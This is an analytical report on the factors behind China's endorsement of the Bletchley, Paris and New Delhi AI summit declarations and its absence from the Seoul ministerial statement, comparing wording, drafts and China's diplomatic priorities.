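# What drives China's endorsement or refusal of AI summit declarations

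## What the four summits produced and what China did

An AI summit declaration is a legally non-binding political text in which governments set out shared views or intentions about artificial intelligence. Governments have met at four AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Each summit ended with at least one declaration and a list of the governments supporting it. Some of the texts are titled "statement", but the difference has no legal meaning, so this report uses "declaration" for all of them.

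China supported the Bletchley text of November 2023, the Paris text of February 2025 and the New Delhi text of February 2026. It is not listed under the statement that ministers adopted in Seoul in May 2024, although it took part in the meeting. Chinese companies build many of the most capable AI models outside the United States, so a declaration without China leaves out a major AI developer. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027, and whoever drafts its text will want to know why China was not listed in Seoul.

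### Why governments agree texts that bind nobody

A declaration needs only the agreement of officials and ministers, so it can be ready in weeks, whereas a treaty usually takes years to negotiate and often needs ratification by parliaments. A declaration can also deal with matters on which no government would yet accept a legal duty.

A week after the summit, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government explained what it had wanted from the Bletchley text. The declaration recorded "an initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI" and of its risks, and gave governments a basis for further work. Frontier AI meant the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Britain commissioned a report on the state of the science from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, with an advisory panel from the participating countries. South Korea agreed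 to co-host a smaller summit within six months, and France agreed to host a full one a year later.

Analysts disagree about how much the summits achieved. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *The AI Seoul Summit* that the Bletchley Declaration made AI safety a top concern of AI policy. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* was less positive, arguing that voluntary commitments without clear regulatory targets show how hard it is to reach enforceable global standards.

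Endorsing a summit declaration is easy, so China's endorsement is weak evidence that it will do what the text describes. If China attends a summit but doesn't endorse its declaration, the decision needs explaining, because China has passed up an easy way to show goodwill in front of the people most likely to notice.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit, which focused narrowly on the safety of frontier AI. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and about losing control of advanced systems. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response, accepting that these might differ. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that Britain published the text on the opening day, 1 November 2023, so the governments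 must have settled the wording before most of the discussion. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), the Chinese delegation called for international cooperation on AI safety and a larger role for developing countries in governing the technology.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. According to the official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a leaders' session by video link on 21 May, and the two countries' technology ministers chaired a session in Seoul the next day. The sessions had different guests, and each produced its own text with its own list of signatories. Much of the confusion about China's position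 comes from treating the two sessions as one.

The number of supporters roughly doubled at the Paris summit in February 2025. China and around 60 other countries signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain did not, according to the Hong Kong public broadcaster RTHK (2025). The signatories wanted AI to be inclusive, open, ethical and safe. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, speaking for China, told the summit that the country was willing to work with others on security and to share its achievements in AI.

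The New Delhi summit of February 2026 moved further from the concerns of Bletchley. Its declaration has seven themes, including skills, access to AI resources, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. Under most of them, the participants only "take note" of a voluntary platform or set of principles. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States, Russia and Iran, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency.

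China's representative in New Delhi was Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance served as the Chinese expert in one of the summit's working groups. He joined several rounds of preparatory consultations and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents, according to the institute's own account, I-AIIG (2026). It is not known whether the drafters adopted any of them, but because a Chinese expert had commented on the drafts, the final version is unlikely to have surprised the Chinese government. No comparable account of Chinese involvement has surfaced for the Seoul summit.

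The table has separate rows for the two Seoul texts and for a statement on safety testing from the second day at Bletchley.

| Date | Host | Text | Endorsers | China's representative and rank | China's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in October 2024) | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Endorsed |
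| 2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Chair's statement on safety testing | 10 countries and the EU, with 10 companies | Wu Zhaohui, according to his ministry | Absent from the list; reason unknown |
| 21 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | None | No invitation, so no decision to make |
| 22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Present; name and rank unknown | Absent from the list; reason unknown |
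| 11 February 2025 | France | Paris statement | About 60 countries | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Endorsed |
| 19 February 2026 | India | New Delhi declaration | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | Endorsed |

The rank of the Chinese delegate does not distinguish the summits where China endorsed the text from those where it did not. China endorsed texts both when it sent a vice premier and when it sent a vice minister, a much lower rank. The delegate in Seoul may have been too junior to commit the government, but nobody can check this without knowing who the delegate was.

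The more useful comparison is between Bletchley and the Seoul ministers' meeting. China's answer changed between the two, although they took place less than seven months apart, Britain hosted or co-hosted both, and 25 countries appear on both lists.

### What counts as endorsement

The summits did not all record support in the same way, so the usual news reports that China "signed" or "refused to sign" a text can be inaccurate. From here on, endorsement means that a government appears, with its consent, on the published list of a text's supporters, whether or not it physically signed anything. Non-endorsement means absence from that list. A government may be absent because it refused, because the host excluded it, or because it had not decided in time, and the list alone doesn't show which.

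Bletchley shows why consent has to be part of the definition. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with a list of countries under the words "The countries represented were" and has no signatures. Read literally, the list records attendance, and a sceptic could say that China only attended.

The countries listed in the Bletchley Declaration, including China, probably endorsed it rather than merely attended the summit. The declaration uses the first person plural throughout ("we affirm", "we resolve"), and "we" can only mean the governments on the list. BusinessLIVE reported that the text was agreed with countries including the United States and China. The British government told Parliament that 28 governments had signed it; "signed" is imprecise, but it shows that Britain thought they had endorsed the text.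 The best evidence is a note under the list, which records that New Zealand, not among the countries represented, "joined the commitment" on 23 October 2024. A country can't join an attendance list a year after the meeting, so this must be a list of supporters.

China's endorsement of the later texts is unambiguous. After the Paris summit, China's ambassador to South Korea, Dai Bing, wrote on social media that China, South Korea, France and more than 60 countries and international organisations had "jointly signed" the statement, according to the Korea Times' *Chinese envoy emphasizes AI cooperation following DeepSeek debate* (2025). In New Delhi, the hosts listed China under the heading "Endorsing countries/international organizations".

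New Zealand's late arrival also shows that the list of endorsers can grow, so a country's absence from it is only accurate as of a particular date. A government that needs more time can, at least in principle, endorse later. Nothing suggests that China did so after Seoul.

### The second day at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley Declaration came out, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of governments and AI companies. The meeting produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement summarizing what the participants concluded. China is not among the listed participants, which were ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union, and the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

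The statement went further than the declaration on one subject, the testing of new models. The participants agreed that developers and governments should assess frontier models for risks, including harmful capabilities, before and after release. Governments took on a growing role, under their own laws, in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models built in their countries. They would work on this with other governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". They also planned to invest in their own testing expertise, move towards shared methods and standards, and, where safe, share results with countries where a model would be in use. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

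China's attendance at the meeting was disputed. Britain had described the meeting as one for "like-minded" participants, had not listed China among them, and declined to say why. China was also missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. The next day, however, China's science ministry said that Wu had attended, The Japan Times reported. The two accounts could both be true, since a host can admit someone to a meeting and leave him off the published list. The British list is therefore a poor guide to who was present.

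China's view of the testing plan is harder to establish. A longer version of the news story seems to survive only as an unofficial copy on a blog, plawiuk (2023). In that version, the Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, and the reporter wondered whether protocol had played a part, because Wu was junior to others at the table. If the copy is accurate, someone believed that China had received the proposal and not agreed to it, but an unofficial blog copy is weak evidence for this.

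China did not endorse the safety-testing statement, but this was not a refusal, because the chair decided which countries to list and had already excluded China from the group. The British government blurred this distinction in its summary for Parliament, where it credited the testing agreement to "an unprecedented range of attendees" over the two days. A reader who did not look up the chair's statement might assume that all 28 countries in the declaration had joined.

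### Two texts at Seoul

Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. They supported cooperation between national AI safety institutes and described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. China had no chance to join them, because it was to take part only in the ministers' session, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. South Korea's presidential office announced this the day before the declaration, and an official explained that the hosts had discussed invitations mainly with those who had attended the Bletchley meeting. That does not fully explain China's absence from the leaders' session, since China had been at Bletchley too. CSIS explained more fully that Seoul followed the Bletchley invitation list, which included China only among the ministers.

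China did not endorse the Seoul Declaration, but that was the hosts' decision, so it is not evidence of what China wanted.

The ministers' meeting is the one that matters here. Its text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May, has sections on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and is best known for a plan to identify the thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. China attended the meeting. It is one of 20 governments on the official participants list, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and is also listed as attending in The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024). The Japanese record also lists the governments that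 adopted the statement, and China is not among them.

Some reports nevertheless describe China as a signatory. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives and companies attended the ministers' session and a parallel forum, "where they signed ministerial and business statements". This is wrong about the ministerial statement. The opening paragraph of the full text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists 27 countries and the European Union as participants, but not China. A separate copy, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), has the same names, as does the list in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

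News reports from the end of the Seoul summit described China's role correctly. *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), a same-day article from the regulatory news service MLex, reported that China attended the meetings but did not join the agreements. The Independent also reported that China took part in the talks and did not sign.

The mistake is understandable because Chinese organisations took part at Seoul. Zhipu AI joined 15 firms from other countries in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge by developers. Chinese participants were also prominent in the ministers' session, where the participants list includes Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, called in his speech there for international "red lines" on the most dangerous AI capabilities and for a testing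 network covering every major centre of AI development. None of these participants spoke for the Chinese government, and a company's pledge does not count as its government's endorsement of a ministerial statement.

The Bletchley list had 28 countries plus the European Union, and the Seoul list had 27 plus the European Union. *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (Philippine News Agency, 2024) gave the Seoul total as 28 countries and international organisations. Readers who remember "28" from both summits could also mistake one list for the other.

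### No stated reason, and no named delegate

The Chinese, South Korean and British governments do not appear to have said publicly why China is not on the ministers' list. Searches in English, Korean and Chinese found neither an explanation nor the Chinese delegate's name. But the searches returned almost only English pages, so there may still be a remark in the Chinese or Korean press.

Official and state sources do little to explain why China did not join the ministers' text. The UK government's closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, celebrated the 27 nations that had joined. In the state-owned China Daily, Yang's (2024) *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* listed the governments behind the leaders' declaration and reported Zhipu AI's pledge, but did not mention China's decision on the ministers' text. A government proud of rejecting a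 bad text would normally let its newspapers report it, while one that had run out of time would have little reason to bring it up. The silence therefore fits a lack of time slightly better, but it would also fit a government that had objections and preferred not to quarrel with its hosts.

A country's absence from a list of endorsers does not by itself show that it rejected the text. Brazil and Ireland, like China, were on the Bletchley list but not on the list of Seoul's ministers, and hardly anyone has suggested that Ireland objected to the Seoul statement. Brazil and Ireland were listed again at New Delhi. Mexico and New Zealand endorsed at Seoul, though they were not on the original Bletchley list.

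Brazil and Ireland also did not endorse the ministers' statement at Seoul, but they are not on the participants list, so the simplest explanation is that they did not take part. China did take part, and it was the only one of the 20 governments on the list that did not endorse the statement.

The participants list is an imperfect guide to who took part. Eight countries endorsed the statement without appearing on it: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. They may have joined online or sent their agreement through diplomatic channels. Brazil and Ireland could in theory also have followed the meeting remotely and then held back from endorsing. The eight endorsements also show that the hosts were collecting support from countries that had not sent anyone to Seoul, so it would be odd for them to turn down an endorsement from China, which had.

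Exclusion, which explains China's absence from the leaders' text, is therefore unlikely to explain its absence from the ministers' text. China either decided not to join or failed to decide in time, and the first seems more likely. China had cleared the Bletchley text by the opening day of that summit, and New Zealand's example suggests that a government that only needed more time could have asked to join afterwards. But this is an inference from the behaviour of other countries. No Chinese official has confirmed it, and no one has shown that China refused to sign at Seoul.

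### Five proposed explanations

China has one unexplained absence across the four summits, at Seoul, so almost any feature unique to that summit will seem to account for it. Analysts have offered five explanations. The first is that China joins when it can accept every phrase of the text and stays away when it cannot. The second is that China endorses texts that give the United Nations a leading place in AI governance, or that promise poorer countries access to AI and help in using it. The third, which is narrower, is that China stayed away because of the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds and the outside testing they would require. These thresholds are defined levels of capability or risk at which a model counts as severely dangerous unless its developer adds safeguards. The fourth is that China uses its decisions to signal its intentions to the American government. The fifth is that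 China's answer depends on its relations with the host country and on whether the invitation treats it as a full participant.

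## Whether the wording of the text decides it

Governments negotiate declarations phrase by phrase, so the obvious explanation for China's absence from the Seoul ministers' list is that the text contained something China could not accept. This argument depends on three premises: China objects to certain words whatever the occasion, the texts it endorsed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi avoid those words, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement contains them.

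Wording can keep a government from signing a declaration. The United States did not sign the Paris text after reportedly raising concerns about its language, which was said to include references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*.

Comparing the four texts can test whether wording explains China's decisions. A phrase that China refuses to accept should appear only in the Seoul text, while a phrase that it insists on should appear in all of the others but not in Seoul's. If a phrase appears in both the Seoul text and one that China endorsed, its presence alone cannot explain why China did not endorse the Seoul text.

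### The four texts compared

| Wording | Bletchley 2023 (endorsed) | Seoul ministers 2024 (not endorsed) | Paris 2025 (endorsed) | New Delhi 2026 (endorsed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 3 mentions | 2 mentions | 3 mentions | None |
| "Multistakeholder" | None | None | 3 mentions | 2 mentions |
| "Shared values" | None | 1 mention | None | None |
| National sovereignty | None | None | None | 1 mention |
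| Allowance for national differences | "national circumstances", twice | "different domestic capacities" | "in compliance with countries frameworks" | "respecting national laws" |
| "Voluntary" | None | None | 1 mention | 10 mentions |
| G7 and OECD | None | None | Both | None |
| World AI Conference in Shanghai | None | None | 1 mention | None |

Human-rights language does not always lead China to refuse a declaration, though Western governments often criticise its human rights record. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to human rights three times in the UK government's text. The Bletchley and Seoul texts share a stock phrase about protecting "human rights and fundamental freedoms".

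The Paris wording on human rights was stronger than Seoul's. In the final version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories endorsed an approach that would enable AI to be "human rights based". The Seoul text does not make human rights the basis of AI. The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit affirmed the importance of acting consistently with "international human rights law", which might worry a government more than a general reference to rights. But they added "in accordance with each state's obligations", so the phrase covers only the law that each government has already accepted. The Paris text also mentions human rights law, as one subject for "global reflection", without that qualification.

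The Chinese government does not seem to have been embarrassed by any of this. In October 2024, five months after Seoul, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, observed that China's leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley's role in international AI governance. After Paris, the state news agency Xinhua repeated the "human rights-based" wording without expressing reservations, in a report China Daily published as *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025). China may well prefer the New Delhi text, which does not mention human rights, but it has not made their omission a condition of signing.

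The word "multistakeholder", which describes governance that involves companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments, explains China's decisions even less well. China endorsed two texts that use the word, even though it has long argued that governments should take the lead in governing the internet and could plausibly have objected. The Seoul text, which China did not endorse, doesn't use the word. Both it and the Bletchley text express the same idea by calling for cooperation with companies, civil society and academia.

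China also accepted favourable references to groups it does not belong to. The Paris signatories acknowledged the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the G7, including the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. They also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety". China thus endorsed praise for the Seoul summit less than nine months after staying off the ministers' list there. The Paris text does not mention the ministers' statement, so China could still have objected to something in it, but it seems unlikely to have objected to the summit as a whole.

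China also does not seem to require any particular phrase. It often invokes "national sovereignty" in its diplomacy, but only the New Delhi text mentions the principle, and China had already endorsed two texts without it. Nor does China seem to require explicit assurances that nothing is binding. The New Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs contains "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, sometimes to describe items as minor as a guidance note, but China also endorsed the Bletchley text, which contains neither word.

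China's preferred vocabulary is also missing from much of what it endorsed. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for AI's "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness", but the word "controllability" appears in none of the four summit texts.

### "Shared values" and "domestic capacities"

Only one phrase in the table, "shared values", passes the test for an objection. The Seoul ministers intended to promote inclusive development of AI "in order to foster our shared values and mutual trust". No such phrase appears in the texts from Bletchley, Paris or New Delhi, which describe governments as sharing only such things as concerns, knowledge and aspirations.

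This phrase plausibly mattered. The United States and its allies often mean liberal democracy when they talk about shared values, and Chinese officials often complain about countries forming blocs on that basis. An official in Beijing checking the text might have asked what values China was supposed to share with the other governments, and who would decide.

But the Seoul ministers did not define their shared values, and the context suggests a harmless meaning, since the phrase appears in a section about spreading the benefits of AI to vulnerable groups. The leaders' Seoul Declaration, agreed the day before without China, called for protecting "democratic values". The ministers' text used the vaguer phrase, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda endorsed it. If the drafters softened the leaders' language to suit more countries, China would have been an obvious one to consider.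 China also speaks of the "common values of humanity" in its own diplomacy, so it does not object to the idea that countries share values.

A phrase's appearance only in the Seoul text is also weak evidence that it kept China away, because the text is long, covers many subjects, and contains much wording with no counterpart in the other declarations. For example, it is the only one of the four that recommends "low-power AI chips", and nobody thinks China stayed away because of that. Evidence that "shared values" was different would have to show that China complained about the phrase or asked the hosts to remove it, and none has surfaced.

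The Seoul text also allows less room for national differences. At Bletchley, governments recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which a government can cite to justify a different policy. The Seoul ministers acknowledged only "different domestic capacities", which suggests that all countries share the same goal and some will take longer to reach it. China has plenty of capacity, so this wording would give it little room to do things differently.

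The difference is small. Elsewhere in the Seoul text, the ministers referred to frameworks "in our respective jurisdictions" and to "applicable domestic and international frameworks", so they did not expect every country to adopt the same rules. A weaker allowance for national differences matters more when a declaration involves more work for governments, and in Seoul the ministers called for work on risk thresholds and outside testing. It would therefore be hard to tell whether a country objected to the allowance or to those plans.

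### A reference to China's own conference

A text can also attract a government by including something it wants. The Paris signatories looked forward to several "next AI milestones" where they could "follow up on our commitments". One was the 2025 World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that Chinese government bodies organise. The others were a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics hosted by Thailand and UNESCO, and the AI for Good summit, which a UN agency runs in Geneva.

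The Paris statement was useful to China because it named the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as a place to continue the work of the summits. About 60 governments endorsed the statement, and China used the conference that July to publish its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text mentions a Chinese event or institution.

The reference to the World AI Conference may have made the Paris text more attractive to China, but China does not need such a reference in order to endorse. It endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which contained nothing similar, and the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention the conference. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that China's representative, Chen Jiachang, drew attention to the next conference in his New Delhi speech.

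### Which came first, the wording or the wish to include China

Even if the three endorsed texts had shared some wording that the Seoul text lacked, this would not show that the wording caused China's decision. Hosts usually show drafts to other governments before a summit, and a host that badly wants China on the list can ask Chinese officials what bothers them and change it. The host's wish to include China would then explain both the agreeable wording and the endorsement. Comparing only the final texts cannot rule out this kind of reverse causation, in which China's expected participation may have shaped the wording.

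A host that adjusts a declaration's text for one group of countries can lose the support of another. South Korea's 2021 climate summit, P4G, is a clear example. According to Lee, in *Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, the South Korean foreign ministry responded to reports that seven countries, including Britain and Germany, had refused to sign the declaration. The ministry explained that it had prepared the text to reflect the positions of both developed and developing countries, and that it considered the participation of the United States and China an important achievement.

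India also wanted as many signatories as possible. On 20 February 2026, the day after the date on the New Delhi declaration, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the government had delayed publication to get more signatures. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said, according to an AFP report published by eNCA as *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 signatories at the time and hoped for more than 80, and the final list has 92.

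The best way to separate the two explanations is to compare drafts. If a host removed a phrase after China complained and China then endorsed the text, the wording mattered, though only because the host was willing to change it. If the wording stayed the same while governments were deciding whether to endorse the text, something else probably determined their decisions. Drafts of the Paris and New Delhi texts are available because the European Commission negotiated both for the EU and had to show them to the member states.

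### The Paris drafts

The European Commission presented drafts of the Paris text to the member states on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and asked for written comments. By 4 February it had a version that reflected their feedback, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Council, where the member states' governments meet, records in *End of Written Procedure* (2025) that all of them had approved the text by the evening of 6 February.

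The earliest full draft available, dated 30 January, appeared in *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Its wording on human rights, the G7 and the OECD is the same as in the final text, and it already mentions the World AI Conference. If China asked for or objected to any of this, the negotiators had settled the matter at least twelve days before the final text came out.

On 4 February, *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the latest drafts had scaled back the summit's ambitions on human rights, job protections and the environment. The drafts also gave the UN more prominence and the OECD less.

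Weaker human-rights language and a smaller role for the OECD would both suit China, but the cuts to job protections and environmental language suggest a more general cause. France was trying to get dozens of governments to agree, including a new American administration with little sympathy for any of these subjects, which usually means removing whatever somebody dislikes. The public part of Hersey's report does not identify who asked for the changes.

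A draft dated 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), shows that the text changed little in the final days. In that draft, the participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The negotiators replaced this with a sentence taking note of discussions in international forums. That sentence was already in the leaked draft of 30 January, so they either returned to older wording or had two versions in circulation. The hosts also added a footnote naming the founding members of a new platform for public-interest AI.

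The other late addition is a footnote to the phrase "multistakeholder dialogues" in the final text, specifying that these should be "in line with the World Summit on the Information Society". At that summit, which the UN held in two parts in 2003 and 2005, governments accepted a role for companies and civil society in running the internet but reserved decisions on public policy for states. A government that disliked the word "multistakeholder" could use the footnote to limit its meaning.

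That description fits China, and the timing suggests that the request came from outside the EU, whose members had already approved the text without the footnote. But China was one of 30 non-EU countries on the first list of signatories, and several of the others also prefer governments to lead. Supporters of multistakeholder governance cite the same UN summit, because it gave companies and civil society a recognised role. The footnote is the best sign in the Paris drafts that somebody negotiated over one of the words in the table, but it doesn't show that China did.

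The EU's papers are also limited, because they record only what the Commission showed to the member states and, in a few cases, who commented. The Austrian Parliament's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a page of document records, lists comments from Austria on 31 January. France would have received China's comments directly but has not published them.

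### The New Delhi drafts and the Chinese expert

Negotiations over the New Delhi text seem to have been short. The Commission announced on 15 January 2026 that it intended to enter discussions on a declaration, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). By 10 February the member states had the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a version marked "revised". The Council circulated the same wording again on 13 February.

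The revised draft is identical to the final declaration except for corrections to spelling and grammar. It already refers to national sovereignty, uses "multistakeholder" twice and "voluntary" ten times, and does not mention human rights. Any bargaining over this wording had ended by 10 February, and the unrevised draft has not surfaced.

Between Vaishnaw's remarks on 20 February and the publication of the list, the number of signatories rose from a little over 70 to 92, although the wording did not change. A change in the text therefore cannot explain why about twenty governments signed in those final days. They may have needed more time for approval at home, or the hosts may have persuaded them. Nobody has published the order in which governments joined, so China could have been among the first or the last.

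China had an earlier opportunity to influence the text through the Tsinghua scholar Liang Zheng. He took part in the working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency", and according to his institute, I-AIIG, he also advised on what the group should produce. The institute credits its account to China's science ministry, which suggests that the government regarded his participation as part of its own work on the summit.

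The declaration's section on the energy and infrastructure that AI needs has almost the same title as Liang's working group. In it, the endorsers recognised that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us" towards efficient AI systems, which goes further than taking note of them. So the section closest to the Chinese expert's work contains some of the declaration's firmer language, on a subject with little political risk for China. Experts from other countries would have worked on it too, so the wording may not be Liang's.

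Other governments had reasons to want soft wording. The United States had refused the Paris text, whose title includes the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", but it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains neither word. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interpreted the American decision as a sign that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation even though it opposes formal global governance of AI. The repeated use of "voluntary" could therefore have been meant for Washington at least as much as for Beijing, since China had endorsed texts with and without these words and the United States had just refused one.

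### Whether China's part in the drafting matters more than the words

Liang's role suggests instead that China cares less about particular phrases than about having helped to write them. The analyst Arthur Herman made a strong version of this argument to Fox News (2024) after China declined to endorse a text on military AI, saying that China is "always wary" of international agreements it did not help design.

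Britain, France and India designed the AI summit declarations that China endorsed, and no evidence shows that China led the design of any of them. It is more plausible that China endorses a declaration when it has had a fair chance to comment on it than that it endorses only texts it designed. This explanation fits New Delhi, because of Liang, and it may fit Bletchley, where China had cleared the text by the opening day. For Paris, the only evidence is the declaration's reference to the World AI Conference, which France could have included as a courtesy without being asked.

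The comparison with Seoul cannot be completed because no draft of the Seoul Ministerial Statement seems to be public, and there is no account of when China received the text or whether it proposed changes. The EU also endorsed the statement, so the Council's archives may contain earlier versions, as they do for Paris and New Delhi. Two drafts from the weeks before the Seoul summit could show whether the hosts had tried to accommodate any participant, but probably not which one.

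A later meeting makes it harder to believe that a few awkward phrases were enough to keep China from agreeing to the Seoul summit's text. In August 2025, South Korea chaired a meeting of digital and AI ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes both China and the United States. The South Korean minister acknowledged differences of opinion over some expressions, but the meeting still produced a joint statement, according to *APEC AI ministerial meeting reaches joint statement in welcome sign* (Yoo, 2025). APEC works by consensus, so the chair had to find wording that China would accept. The hosts of the Seoul summit had no such rule and could publish their text with the governments that agreed to it, so they had less reason to keep redrafting it for China.

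## United Nations and development language

China may care more about who governs AI and who benefits from it than about individual phrases. Its diplomats regularly ask for the United Nations to lead AI governance and for poorer countries to get access to the technology and help in using it. If these priorities explain China's decisions, it should endorse declarations that offer at least one of these and decline to sign the rest.

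UN-centred language gives the United Nations or its resolutions a leading place in AI governance, for example by committing governments to a UN process. A passing mention of a UN body does not count. Development language is about access to AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, and capacity-building, which means helping a country acquire the skills, equipment and institutions it needs. A reference to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health and similar matters, counts here as development language. A text can have either kind of language without the other. For example, a declaration could promise affordable computing power to every country without mentioning the UN.

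### What China has asked for

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) twelve days before the Bletchley summit opened. The initiative supported talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. It called for more representation for developing countries and for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries". It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI.

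China then took the development request to the UN General Assembly, where it led the resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, less than six weeks after the Seoul summit. The resolution covers only non-military AI and encourages richer countries, and developing countries that are able to, to train people, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025).

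Although the China-led resolution has strong language on development, it gives the UN a smaller role in AI governance than Chinese diplomats usually claim for it. The Assembly supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, but on AI it recognised only that the UN system has an important role in capacity-building. China either didn't ask for more or gave it up to win wide support.

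By the time China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, it could support specific UN bodies. In September 2024, UN members had adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. It provided for a scientific panel to supply evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others would meet. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) explains that a General Assembly resolution later created both. In the action plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for both to start work early, for governments to "take the U.N. as the main channel", and for capacity-building to be "high on the agenda". One of the plan's thirteen points is about safety.

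Chinese officials repeated the "main channel" formula in 2026. Li Song, China's ambassador to the UN organisations in Vienna, used it at an energy and climate forum in April, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). In May, Chen Jiachang, the vice minister who had represented China in New Delhi, promoted AI governance "within the UN framework" at UN headquarters, according to Zhang (2026), in *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*. Ambassador Jia Guide called the UN the main channel on 6 July, at the first meeting of the Global Dialogue in Geneva. He added that countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

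President Xi Jinping was more restrained eleven days later, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked governments only to "recognize the important role of the United Nations". He was also celebrating the creation of China's own international AI organisation, which might explain the milder wording, but one sentence in a speech is weak evidence of a change in policy. On development, he offered 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, and the use of a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

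### Why China prefers the United Nations

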